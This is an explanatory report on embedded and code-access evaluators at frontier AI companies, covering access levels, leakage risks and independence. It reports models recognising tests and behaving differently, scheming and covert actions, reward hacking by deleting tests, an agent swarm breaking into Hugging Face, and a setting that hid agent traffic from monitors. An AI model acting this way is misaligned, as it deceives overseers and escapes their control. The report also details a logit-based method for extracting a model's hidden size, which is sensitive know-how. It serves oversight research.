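# Inspectors with Code Access Running AI Evaluations Alongside Developers: Benefits, Privacy and Security

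## What code access and joint evaluation mean

Companies that build advanced AI models have begun to let outsiders examine them with access to source code, training records and unreleased versions. Here, "inspector" means any such outsider, whether from a private body, a government or an international organisation. An embedded evaluator is an inspector from an independent organisation who works inside the developer, usually on its premises and devices. A joint evaluation is a test that inspectors and the developer's staff set up or run together on the developer's systems. This access may let inspectors check safety claims that nobody can check from outside, but it could also expose trade secrets, security details and personal data.

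In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An inspector in that position might read the log of an AI agent that spent the night repairing a training job. The inspector might then check the settings of the monitor that scans such logs for bad behavior, see that it raises an alarm at any suspicion score above 0.8, and message the engineer who chose that number to ask why it isn't 0.6. This example is imaginary, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) includes agent logs, monitoring systems and messaging channels among the things it suggests opening to embedded evaluators. An ordinary outside tester would see none of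 these, because they reach the model only through an API, a connection over which software sends requests and receives answers.

### Code, and what is not code

"Code" here means four kinds of software. Training code feeds data to the model, measures its errors and adjusts it. Serving code loads the finished model and handles requests, which includes adding the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), connecting tools and passing text through safety filters. A test harness gives a model a set of tasks and scores the answers. It also sets the number of attempts, the time limit and the available tools, so the same model can score well in one harness and badly in another. Monitoring configuration determines which activity a monitor reads, what triggers an alarm and who receives it. It is usually the shortest of the four, but a single wrong line can leave a whole class of agents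 unmonitored.

The model is distinct from the code and consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and suitable code can run the model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in its training. Training data are the texts and examples that went in, and logs are the record of what happened afterwards. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether models scheme against their developers, has listed what an outsider would want to assess a training run, most of which isn't code: intermediate checkpoints, rollouts (records of the model's attempts at training tasks), the simulated environments in which it made those attempts, the reward signals it received, and the datasets of worked examples.

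Access to code is only partial access. Suppose a program rewards a model for making software tests pass. An inspector can read the whole program and find nothing wrong with it, even though the rollouts show the model deleting the tests to collect its reward. With only the rollouts, the inspector would see the deletions but might never learn which rule rewarded them. Developers therefore tend to offer code together with other kinds of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's list for its November 2026 pilots, which includes source code, checkpoints, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff.

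### How much of the model an inspector sees

Access to the model comes in degrees, usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box. With black-box access, an inspector sends inputs and reads outputs, but even this can go well beyond what a customer gets. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) is a taxonomy in which black-box access can include the use of earlier checkpoints, "helpful-only" versions that were never trained to refuse, the model's raw written reasoning, and a switch that turns off the safety filters.

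Grey-box access adds some of the internals. At each step a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score *z*, known as a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

A black-box inspector sees only the tokens that the model samples. If a model gives a particular dangerous reply to a prompt with probability *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a reply that occurs once in 10,000 tries, that chance is about 63 per cent after 10,000 tries, and reaching 95 per cent takes roughly 30,000. An inspector who can read log-probabilities can add them up for the tokens of that reply and calculate its probability in one pass instead of thousands of tries. This works only for a reply that the inspector can write down in advance, and many kinds of bad behaviour have thousands of possible wordings.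 Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on the inspector's own data to see what abilities it reveals.

Full white-box access covers everything, including the weights. The inspector can read and change the activations (the numbers inside the network while it processes an input), compute gradients (how the output would shift with each small change inside the model), and fine-tune the model toward any goal by writing a custom loss function, the formula that training is designed to minimise. The inspector can also use activations to build a probe, a small classifier that checks for, for example, an internal sign of lying. The inspector doesn't need a copy of the model for this because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, a developer can offer white-box tools through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers.

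They then define three access levels that combine model access with the information and time an inspector also needs. Each level includes everything in the previous one.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Working time | What the inspector can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, written reasoning and a filter switch | Topics in and out of the training data, system prompt, the developer's assertions about its own tests, design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Find obvious weaknesses and give basic assurance |
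| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the inspector's data, sampling settings, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool configurations, run-time settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | Design and repeat tailored tests, put safeguards under real pressure |
| AL3 | Adds all activations, gradients and logits, custom loss functions and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, the design of agent software, full internal test reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | Probe the upper limit of a model's abilities, look for deliberate underperformance, check the developer's reported results |

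The paper proposes AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for step changes or cases where the release decision depends on the result. It also matches the levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. The paper acknowledges that the Code can be read differently and that its account of what companies grant relies only on public information. At the time, the access companies gave fell well short of the levels in the table. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. That last point has started to change, since OpenAI agreed in November to let the interpretability firm Goodfire analyse its models' internals.

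None of the three levels includes source code. The taxonomy covers tests of a model's dangerous abilities, so an inspector with full AL3 access could know a great deal about the model without knowing whether anyone had switched on monitoring for the agents that use it. For questions like that, the later paper on embedded assessments lists access to infrastructure, staff and documents. Its standard is employee-like access, comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments inside the company, or of senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. Charnock and colleagues add that, by default, the developer should grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse and explains that reason to the evaluator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase,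 "employee-equivalent access".

### Who runs the test

Who runs the test is a separate question from what the inspector may see. In the most guarded arrangement, the inspector writes a test and the developer runs it. The developer sees the questions, the scoring rules and every answer, while the inspector sees only what the developer sends back. Almost nothing confidential leaves the company. But the developer could train the model on the questions, pick a flattering checkpoint, or run the test five times and report the best run. Even an engineer acting in good faith could set too short a time limit and get a reassuringly low score for a dangerous ability, and the inspector would have no way to notice. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding something similar about his company's long public risk reports: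 "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Alternatively, the inspector runs the test on the developer's machines. METR worked this way in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The inspector chooses the settings, reads the raw transcripts and can repeat a run that looks odd. The developer owns the machines and can record every command, so the test is not really secret from it. The developer also still controls which model runs under the name being tested. An inspector who cannot read the serving code has to trust that the version under test is the version in use, and code access helps the inspector check this. The inspector can also distort the results. Clumsy prompting makes a model look safer than it is, and an evaluator who wants a striking finding may read too much into an ambiguous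 transcript. The developer has the same transcripts and can object.

In the closest form of cooperation, both sides design the test and run it together. The developer's engineers know where the logs are and which failures they have already seen, while the inspectors bring suspicions the engineers may no longer have. Everyone sees the test and the results, so it is difficult to swap models unnoticed. The risk is instead that working together will affect the inspectors' judgement. An inspector who has depended on the engineers' help for weeks may drop a line of inquiry because the engineers find it silly, and a reader of the final report can't easily tell whose idea of a reasonable test prevailed. The developer also keeps its knowledge of the test, which makes the test less useful for the next model. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is close to this form of cooperation, since its main audience is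 OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

Real engagements mix these forms. Results from an evaluation run by an inspector would probably convince a sceptical outsider more than results from a friendlier joint project with the same access, but the joint project may well find and fix more faults in a month.

### What the access puts at risk

Developers most readily raise concerns about intellectual property, especially algorithmic secrets, meaning training methods and design choices that would help a competitor build a similar model. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had a contractual right to redact material from the report before publication, and it used this right on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at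 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's explanation that the redactions aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Such information can leak without theft, because evaluators who serve several companies carry what they have learned from one to the next. One remedy in the embedded-assessments paper is a cooling-off period during which a former inspector may not work for the inspected company or its competitors.

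Security is a separate interest, though the two overlap. The exact threshold at which a filter blocks questions about pathogens has little commercial value, but an attacker who knew it could write questions that stay just below it. The same goes for the hostile prompts a developer has used to train its model to refuse. Weights matter for both reasons, because a rival could sell the model and a thief could run it without any safeguards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes roughly this division when it explains that the company cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

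The third interest is the privacy of users and staff. An agent's log might include a medical letter that a customer pasted into a request. An incident report might name the engineer who dismissed an alert, and internal chat channels are full of remarks that their writers never meant for outsiders. This interest gets much less attention than the other two. The January taxonomy lists two main challenges of wider access: security risks, including leaks of intellectual property, and demands on the developer's staff. The "privacy-preserving" tools it discusses are mainly meant to protect the developer's proprietary information. Yet personal data are in one way harder to handle, because a company can decide to show an inspector its own secrets, but the customer has not agreed to let an inspector see the medical letter.

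### The pledges of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the AI industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. His reasons were that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The first of his three proposed steps, ahead of coordination among companies in democracies and then among governments, was for every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. Amodei called these evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic was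 "unilaterally committing to this step now".

Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the promise included desks, access badges and a right for the evaluators to publish key findings without Anthropic's editorial control, even findings about "the access they received or didn't receive". Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams.

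Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X the same day. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea", wrote "we will do the same" and promised more news soon (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He did not specify a date, the systems covered or any publication rights, so what he committed to depends almost entirely on what "the same" refers to.

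Other company heads expressed support but did not commit to giving inspectors access. Elon Musk of xAI replied within hours that he agreed with Amodei. Charnock and colleagues say both Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have signalled general support for embedded assessments. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the "direction is correct" but the details needed refining, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026).

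Even the firmer promises called for caution. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" unit in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. Anthropic moved quickly, and METR's employee-like access had begun by 15 October. Anthropic's right to redact is only just compatible with a promise of no editorial control. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but few readers of the September essay would have guessed how much of the evidence would stay private. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's November pilots fall short of what Altman pledged. He notes that OpenAI did not mention the September post and instead presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to partner with external auditors or evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November,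 goes further than promises and includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation on frontier AI.

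## The argument for access: what outside testing cannot show

The case for letting inspectors inside is older than the pledges of September 2026. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made it in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models could do little but send inputs, read outputs and consult a few summary documents. They compared this to judging software without reading or changing its source code. They wanted auditors to have both white-box access to the model and "outside-the-box" access, their term for source code, documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. Google was among the developers who disagreed. Lobbying the European Union in 2021, it had claimed that there would always be better ways to check an AI system "than direct access to source code", such as testing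 inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated, but they also wrote that deeper access, though necessary, is not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

Other writers have since widened the argument. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) combined it with a study of how to keep remote evaluations secure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) describes outsiders' access to internals and source code as still "highly limited", and predicts that this access will matter more as black-box testing reaches its limits. By September the focus had moved from the model to the company, and Charnock and colleagues wrote mainly about how developers use and supervise their own models internally. The case for access now consists of several arguments, which support different kinds of access and differ a good deal in strength.

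### Rare faults

In an invented example, a developer's agents send every risky command to a safety filter, but the program lets the command through if the filter takes more than two seconds to respond. This happens in one task out of 10,000. An outsider who runs 3,000 independent tests has only a 26 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, and would need to run about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

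A clean result is also weak evidence. Someone who runs 3,000 tests and finds nothing can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the fault affects fewer than about one task in 1,000 (as a rule of thumb, three divided by the number of tests). If the company's agents complete a million tasks a day, about 100 of those tasks include an unfiltered command, yet the system would pass the outsider's 3,000 tests about three times out of four. An inspector who reads the code may see the two-second rule immediately.

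Real tests can do worse or better than this. If the filter is slow only when the servers are busy, and the tester works on quiet ones, even 30,000 tests will find nothing. But good testers choose their tasks deliberately. One who suspects a time limit can send enormous inputs to slow the filter down, and might find the fault in an afternoon. Still, black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because, as Casper and colleagues point out, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system without further assumptions.

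The example also makes reading code look too easy. A large developer may have millions of lines of it, and dangerous lines are usually hard to spot. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found that changing a single setting made Anthropic's monitoring misclassify the traffic of internal agents, and it described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. So the flaw was very hard to find from outside, but someone who had a copy of the code and didn't know the infrastructure might have missed it too.

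Inspectors can limit how much code they read by starting from a claim, such as "we monitor every agent", and asking an engineer which parts of the code make it true. They can also use AI models to search the rest, although if they use the developer's own model, they have to trust something they are inspecting. This makes the job manageable, but the inspectors' coverage then depends on which claims they choose and whether staff direct them honestly.

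Code access doesn't help with rare faults in the model itself. If a trained model misbehaves in one task out of 10,000, the cause is spread over its weights, not contained in any line of code. For such faults Casper and colleagues rely on white-box methods. An auditor can use gradients to search directly for inputs that make the model fail, and can disturb the model's internal representations to bring out failures that are hard to trigger with text. One of their examples is sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering the user's opinions. A white-box auditor can train a classifier to read the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier can't do it, that is stronger evidence that the model won't tailor its answers to the user's politics than a black-box auditor could get from a thousand conversations in which the model treats liberals and conservatives alike.

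Casper and colleagues admit that, when they wrote, researchers could not yet understand in detail how the best models work. Outsiders can also get some of these benefits without access. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model, then found that the attacks also worked on these closed models.

### Whether the tested model is the one in use

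An API identifies the model to the tester only by name, and the developer can change the weights, system prompt, filters or tools behind it without the tester noticing. If the model is in a public product, the tester can open a customer account, send the same prompts through it and compare the answers. The tester can't make this comparison for a model that only the developer's staff and agents use, because it isn't available through a customer account.

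Ordinary drift seems a more likely problem than deliberate swaps, because staff keep fine-tuning internal models and giving them new tools and permissions. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for remote testers, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the testers would struggle to verify that the copy is accurate. They add that keeping it up to date could be more trouble for the developer than letting the testers in.

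This argument is logically very strong. Without cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer, outside testers can't be sure which model they are testing, however many tests they run. Access to the code doesn't fully solve this problem either, since an inspector who has read the program still has to establish that the company is running that version. But an inspector inside the company can also compare deployment records, logs and engineers' casual remarks. A developer can fool an outsider just by putting the wrong model behind one name, while fooling an inspector who sees all of this evidence would probably require the help of quite a few employees.

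### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it matters when the model behaves differently as a result. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, described a steep rise in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025). He put awareness at 1 to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at 20.6 per cent for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Some models searched for the grading script during the test.

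If a model behaves better whenever it detects a test, running 30,000 tests instead of 3,000 will mostly repeat the same reassuring result. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations can stay informative about real use only if their designers account for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

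The best evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is an experiment Apollo Research ran with OpenAI on the model o3. The researchers edited o3's written reasoning and counted how often it took covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test, the rate rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, it fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), which Apollo wrote with the audit research institute AVERI, notes that this experiment is impossible with black-box access because it requires editing the model's reasoning midway. Editing may also put a model into states it would seldom reach by itself, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

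Reading a model's reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's Mythos Preview, stated awareness appeared in 0.8 per cent of cases, while probes and a tool that puts activations into words found unstated awareness in 6.5 per cent. Test awareness can also make good results harder to trust. In October 2026 Apollo Research found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being tested much more often, at one point writing "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought". This made Apollo less confident in the improvement.

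All this makes a good case for access to raw reasoning and activations, and for permission to switch off a model's internal signs of suspicion during a test. Such access may become more important. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, warns that competition could push developers towards models whose reasoning people can't read, which would leave activations as the main evidence. But a developer could supply all of this through an API, and source code would add little. The stronger reason to work inside the company is that inspectors can read logs of the model's ordinary work, where the tasks are real. A model may still suspect a test while it repairs a real training job, but any effect of that suspicion is then part of how it behaves in the company's actual use.

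### Before the final checkpoint

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that such tests could not have caught the agents' attack on Hugging Face, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst possible outcomes could also occur that early, such as a misaligned model running copies of itself inside the company without permission or interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to alarms.

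Earlier testing doesn't by itself require evaluators to work in the developer's office, though the point about timing seems hard to dispute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has suggested testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including when a model still in training passes the previous best. A developer could open those checkpoints to outsiders over an API. The Hugging Face case also doesn't prove that embedded evaluators would have stopped the attack, since they might have been examining something else at the time.

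Apollo had made a more ambitious argument in July, about scheming, which it defines as a model covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding its intentions or abilities from its developers. According to Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), a scheming model escapes detection in its final form only if two conditions hold. It must be good at choosing when to misbehave, so that it does nothing flagrant while watched, and its reasoning must be too obscure for anyone to work out what it would have done in other circumstances. An earlier checkpoint may fail one of these conditions because it is clumsier or writes down plans that later training teaches it to hide. An inspector who can test a series of checkpoints therefore has a chance of catching the tendency while it is still visible.

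Training records could show more than the checkpoints can. Suppose an early checkpoint obeys a rule only to avoid being changed by training. A test can show that the model does this when tested, but only the records can show whether it also did so during training and was rewarded for it, which would be much worse. The records can also help locate the cause, which matters because one faulty dataset is easier to fix than a pressure that comes from hundreds of training environments.

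Apollo would also like to see a log of the developer's own repairs. When engineers notice alarming reasoning, they may add examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. Each repair can be sensible, but after enough of them the developer may have trained the model to write nicer reasoning without changing what it does. An outsider looking at the finished model could not tell how many repairs the developer had made.

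Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) turns this into four claims that a developer should be able to defend:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion.
- The model never attempted subversion during internal use.
- The developer would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

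Outside testers can do much to check the second claim, but they need records that exist only inside the company to check the first and third.

The weakness of the science is a serious objection here, and much of the objection comes from Apollo itself. Apollo says that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that, because nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, it isn't clear how to test for one "even with perfect access". Beyond scheming, Casper and colleagues describe a gap between the tools auditors have and those they need, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the field of third-party assessment for frontier models "relatively nascent".

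Apollo Research replies that developers won't open their training runs until the field has good methods, which it can't develop without seeing training runs. It proposes starting small. A developer could share only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, or open an old run whose secrets have lost most of their value. This seems reasonable, but the first inspections would then be research into how to inspect, so a clean report from one shouldn't reassure anybody very much. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers granting access.

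### Context and follow-up questions

Many of the benefits of inside access are more mundane. Setting up fine-tuning for a large model can take weeks or months of trial and error, as Casper and colleagues explain, and an auditor with the developer's code and settings can skip most of that. The developer's engineers also know how to get the best results from their own models. After an early audit by METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their methods.

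Some questions also arise partway through an evaluation. An odd pattern in a log may be a serious failure or a test that somebody forgot to label, and evaluators working on site may be able to ask a person nearby who knows which it is. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three outsiders worked at OpenAI for six days, asked how the company had put its datasets together and requested a fuller set of transcripts. Charnock and colleagues also expect embedded evaluators to be better at spotting omissions, since they can compare what the developer tells them with what they see.

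Remote evaluators can ask questions too, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge. The main difference is that asking remotely takes more effort, especially when the answer is sensitive and somebody has to approve sending it off-site. This argument is therefore weaker in principle than the one about model identity, but it may matter more in practice, because an evaluator with a deadline doesn't ask a question that will take two weeks to answer.

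Charnock and colleagues claim five benefits for embedded assessments, including this kind of depth and flexibility. They also claim that embedded evaluators can assess risks that depend on a company's internal systems, and can reach sensitive systems under stronger security. They expect these evaluators to find vulnerabilities before they lead to incidents. When an incident does happen, they expect the investigation to go faster because the contracts, permissions and working knowledge are already in place.

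The claim about finding vulnerabilities early is also meant to appeal to developers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote that it had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", and Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded evaluators could save companies some of that cost. Apollo Research is less sure that training-run assessments will pay for themselves in this way, because developers already look hard for faults that damage their products and know their own systems better than any visitor does. Outsiders are most useful for finding faults that developers have less reason to look for. If Apollo is right, companies will tend to provide too little of the most valuable kind of access while it stays voluntary.

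These arguments are about what inspectors could find with access, not how often they actually find something important that a good outside tester would have missed. Measuring that would require counting such findings over many inspections, ideally with a second team testing the same models from outside. When Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper, they could cite two embedded assessments, one with a single evaluator.

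### Why on-site access can be safer than remote access

A company could protect its secrets by hosting outside evaluators in its office, because a remote evaluator needs a way in over the internet, usually a password or digital key. Stolen credentials are among the most common ways attackers enter an organisation's systems, and a leaked key can keep working for months. If the evaluator is a small nonprofit with weak security, a thief can attack the nonprofit instead of the developer. According to Charnock and colleagues, an intruder with this kind of access might copy the weights, remove safety controls or plant a backdoor, and the danger is greatest when the connection offers grey-box or white-box tools.

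An evaluator on site can work on the company's own devices in a secure room, with an escort if necessary, so the developer doesn't have to open a connection to the outside. Casper and colleagues proposed such rooms in 2024 for auditors with full white-box access, and compared the arrangement to the International Atomic Energy Agency's on-site inspections of nuclear facilities.

This comparison is fair only between evaluators who see equally sensitive material. A black-box tester who sees nothing secret is still safer than either. Being on site also creates its own risk, as Charnock and colleagues concede. Evaluators may overhear conversations or see work outside the scope of their review, and staff may tell them things in casual conversation that they would not put in a document.

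How good the trade is depends on the kind of secret. Apollo Research separates information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that fits into a few sentences, such as a detail of an algorithm. Evaluators can't easily take the first kind if they work on the developer's machines and the developer limits how much data can leave them. But they can remember the second kind, and the usual protection for that is a non-disclosure agreement. So the office is probably safer than the internet for weights and datasets, but it may well be worse for algorithmic secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be the bigger risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another.

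### Inspectors who become colleagues

Working alongside engineers can affect embedded evaluators' judgement, as in any joint evaluation. The evaluators also need the company's permission to return, and some may hope to work there. Even without these incentives, it is harder to report that the monitoring team missed something after eating with its members for three months.

Financial incentives can push the same way. Casper and colleagues describe how companies in other fields shop around for lenient auditors, which can start a race to the bottom. They also noted in 2024 that METR had close relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the details were not public. More recently, Mowshowitz relayed a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, the interpretability firm among its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI's interest makes its relationship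 with Goodfire unusual, whatever the quality of Goodfire's work, although the refusal can be read as a sign of independence.

Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that tries to deal with such pressures. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would exclude organisations that a frontier company owns, governs or has other significant business with, and would ban any payment that depends on the findings. Evaluators would keep full editorial control and could speak directly to the company's board. They would also be protected from retaliatory lawsuits and have funding that they could expect to keep after an unflattering report. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, but also people from organisations whose work is evaluating AI models.

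These conditions address money and threats much better than they address friendship. To counter friendship, the letter asks companies to embed several organisations with different viewpoints and to let them publish their disagreements with one another and with the company's employees. A team that had grown too friendly with the company would then risk embarrassment if another team with the same access reported something it had left out.

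A second reply is that staying outside doesn't make evaluators independent either. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even outsiders' API access is at the developer's discretion. A company can cut off a critical remote tester as easily as a critical embedded one, and the remote tester knows less about what it isn't seeing. This is true, but the stakes are different because the public will probably trust an embedded evaluator more. Casper and colleagues warn that a poor audit can be worse than none if it creates undeserved trust in a system. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) accepts that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter likewise asks companies to use embedding in addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers,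 not in place of them.

The small size of the field complicates both replies. Charnock and colleagues observe that few organisations are qualified to do this work. A developer that dislikes one evaluator therefore has few alternatives, which is some protection. But an evaluator also has only a handful of companies to evaluate, so losing one would be a serious setback.

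## What can leak, and how

Few organisations can do this work, so the same people may read one developer's training code and, a few months later, a rival's. Developers have good reason to worry about this, but their secrets differ greatly in how easily they leak and who gains from them. A competitor might save months of work by hearing one sentence about a failed experiment, while a thief would need to obtain an enormous file to run a stolen model.

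### From weights to overheard remarks

Weights are probably the most valuable thing an inspector could take, and a leaked copy can't be recovered. They are also among the hardest things to take unnoticed. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which would take about 22 hours to copy over a connection limited to 100 megabits per second. That gives the developer's security team a fair chance of noticing.

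Inspectors seldom need a copy of the model's weights, though. They can work with what Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call "de facto white-box" access, which involves no copying. With this access, a careless inspector is a bigger worry than a dishonest one, because an intruder could get in through the inspector's account and look for a way around the limits on it.

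Inspectors may also come across other people's credentials. AI agents working on a company's systems use passwords and digital keys, and an agent may print one into its log, where anyone who reads the log can see it.

Algorithmic secrets mainly benefit competitors. A developer may never find out that one has leaked, because a rival using a stolen idea looks the same as one that came up with it independently. Charnock and colleagues separate explicit knowledge, such as a company's research strategy or its process for developing models, from tacit knowledge, such as how its engineers go about improving an agent. Tacit knowledge is harder to mark as confidential than a document is.

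Tacit knowledge can also leak through a question. An inspector who has just left one company might ask engineers at the next why they don't check their training tasks for a certain fault. The engineers could reasonably guess that another company does check and found it worthwhile, even though the inspector hasn't disclosed a document or obviously broken a promise. If the check makes models safer, the public probably benefits from this leak, and spreading good safety practice is one of the more useful things a travelling inspector could do. But a technique that makes monitoring more efficient may also do the same for training.

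Knowledge of the security architecture is more useful to attackers. METR found a setting that made Anthropic's monitoring misclassify its agents' traffic. Until Anthropic fixed the fault, anyone else who learned of the setting could have used it to hide activity from the monitors. Such knowledge usually loses most of its value after the fix, so delaying publication often solves the problem. Delay helps less with the general design of a defence, which a company may keep for years. Published details could also end up in the training data of new models, since developers train them on text from the web.

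Inspectors can also leak what they overhear while working in the company's offices. According to Charnock and colleagues, this may include concerns that employees haven't raised with management. If such a remark gets back to the company, it harms the employee who made it.

Inspectors' notes can leak long after the visit if someone steals them or a court demands them. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court's order that the bank Capital One hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Information can also leak through the software inspectors use. An inspector who pastes a developer's logs into a rival company's AI model for a summary sends those logs to the rival's servers, unless the inspector runs the model somewhere else.

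### What output scores reveal

A developer that opens only part of a model can give away more than it intended. The neatest demonstration uses logits, the model's scores for possible next tokens. The model computes them in its last step by multiplying a hidden vector *h*, a list of *d* numbers that it has computed from the text so far, by a fixed matrix *W*:

*z* = *W h*

*W* has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so the model may turn a few thousand hidden numbers into 100,000 scores. The number *d*, called the hidden size or width, is a design choice that developers often keep secret. It gives a clue to the whole model's size.

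A toy model has five tokens and a hidden size of 2. One prompt gives the scores (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, 1, −1). Any other prompt can only give a mixture of these two lists, such as three times the first plus twice the second, which is (3, 2, 5, 8, 1). This is because the model computes all five scores from only two hidden numbers.

The same holds for real models. Scores from *n* prompts form a matrix *Z* = *W H*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden vectors. The rank of *Z* is the size of the largest set of its columns in which none is a mixture of the others, and it can't exceed *d*. As an outsider sends more prompts, the rank rises to *d* and then stops, provided *W* and *H* have rank *d*, which they nearly always do. So anyone who can collect full scores from slightly more than *d* prompts can work out *d*, the hidden size.

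Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this method on models that OpenAI was selling, with the company's permission. Because computers round numbers, the team looked for a sharp drop in the singular values of *Z*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes. They first tested the method on six open models whose hidden sizes were public, and five of their estimates were right or off by one. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

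OpenAI's API gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, not full scores, but it let customers add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens of their choice into the top five, beside a fixed reference token. All five log-probabilities contain the same unknown normalising term, so subtracting one from another removes it and, after correcting for the bias, gives the difference between the two tokens' scores. By repeating this for other groups of four tokens, the researchers could rebuild the full scores for a prompt.

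| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
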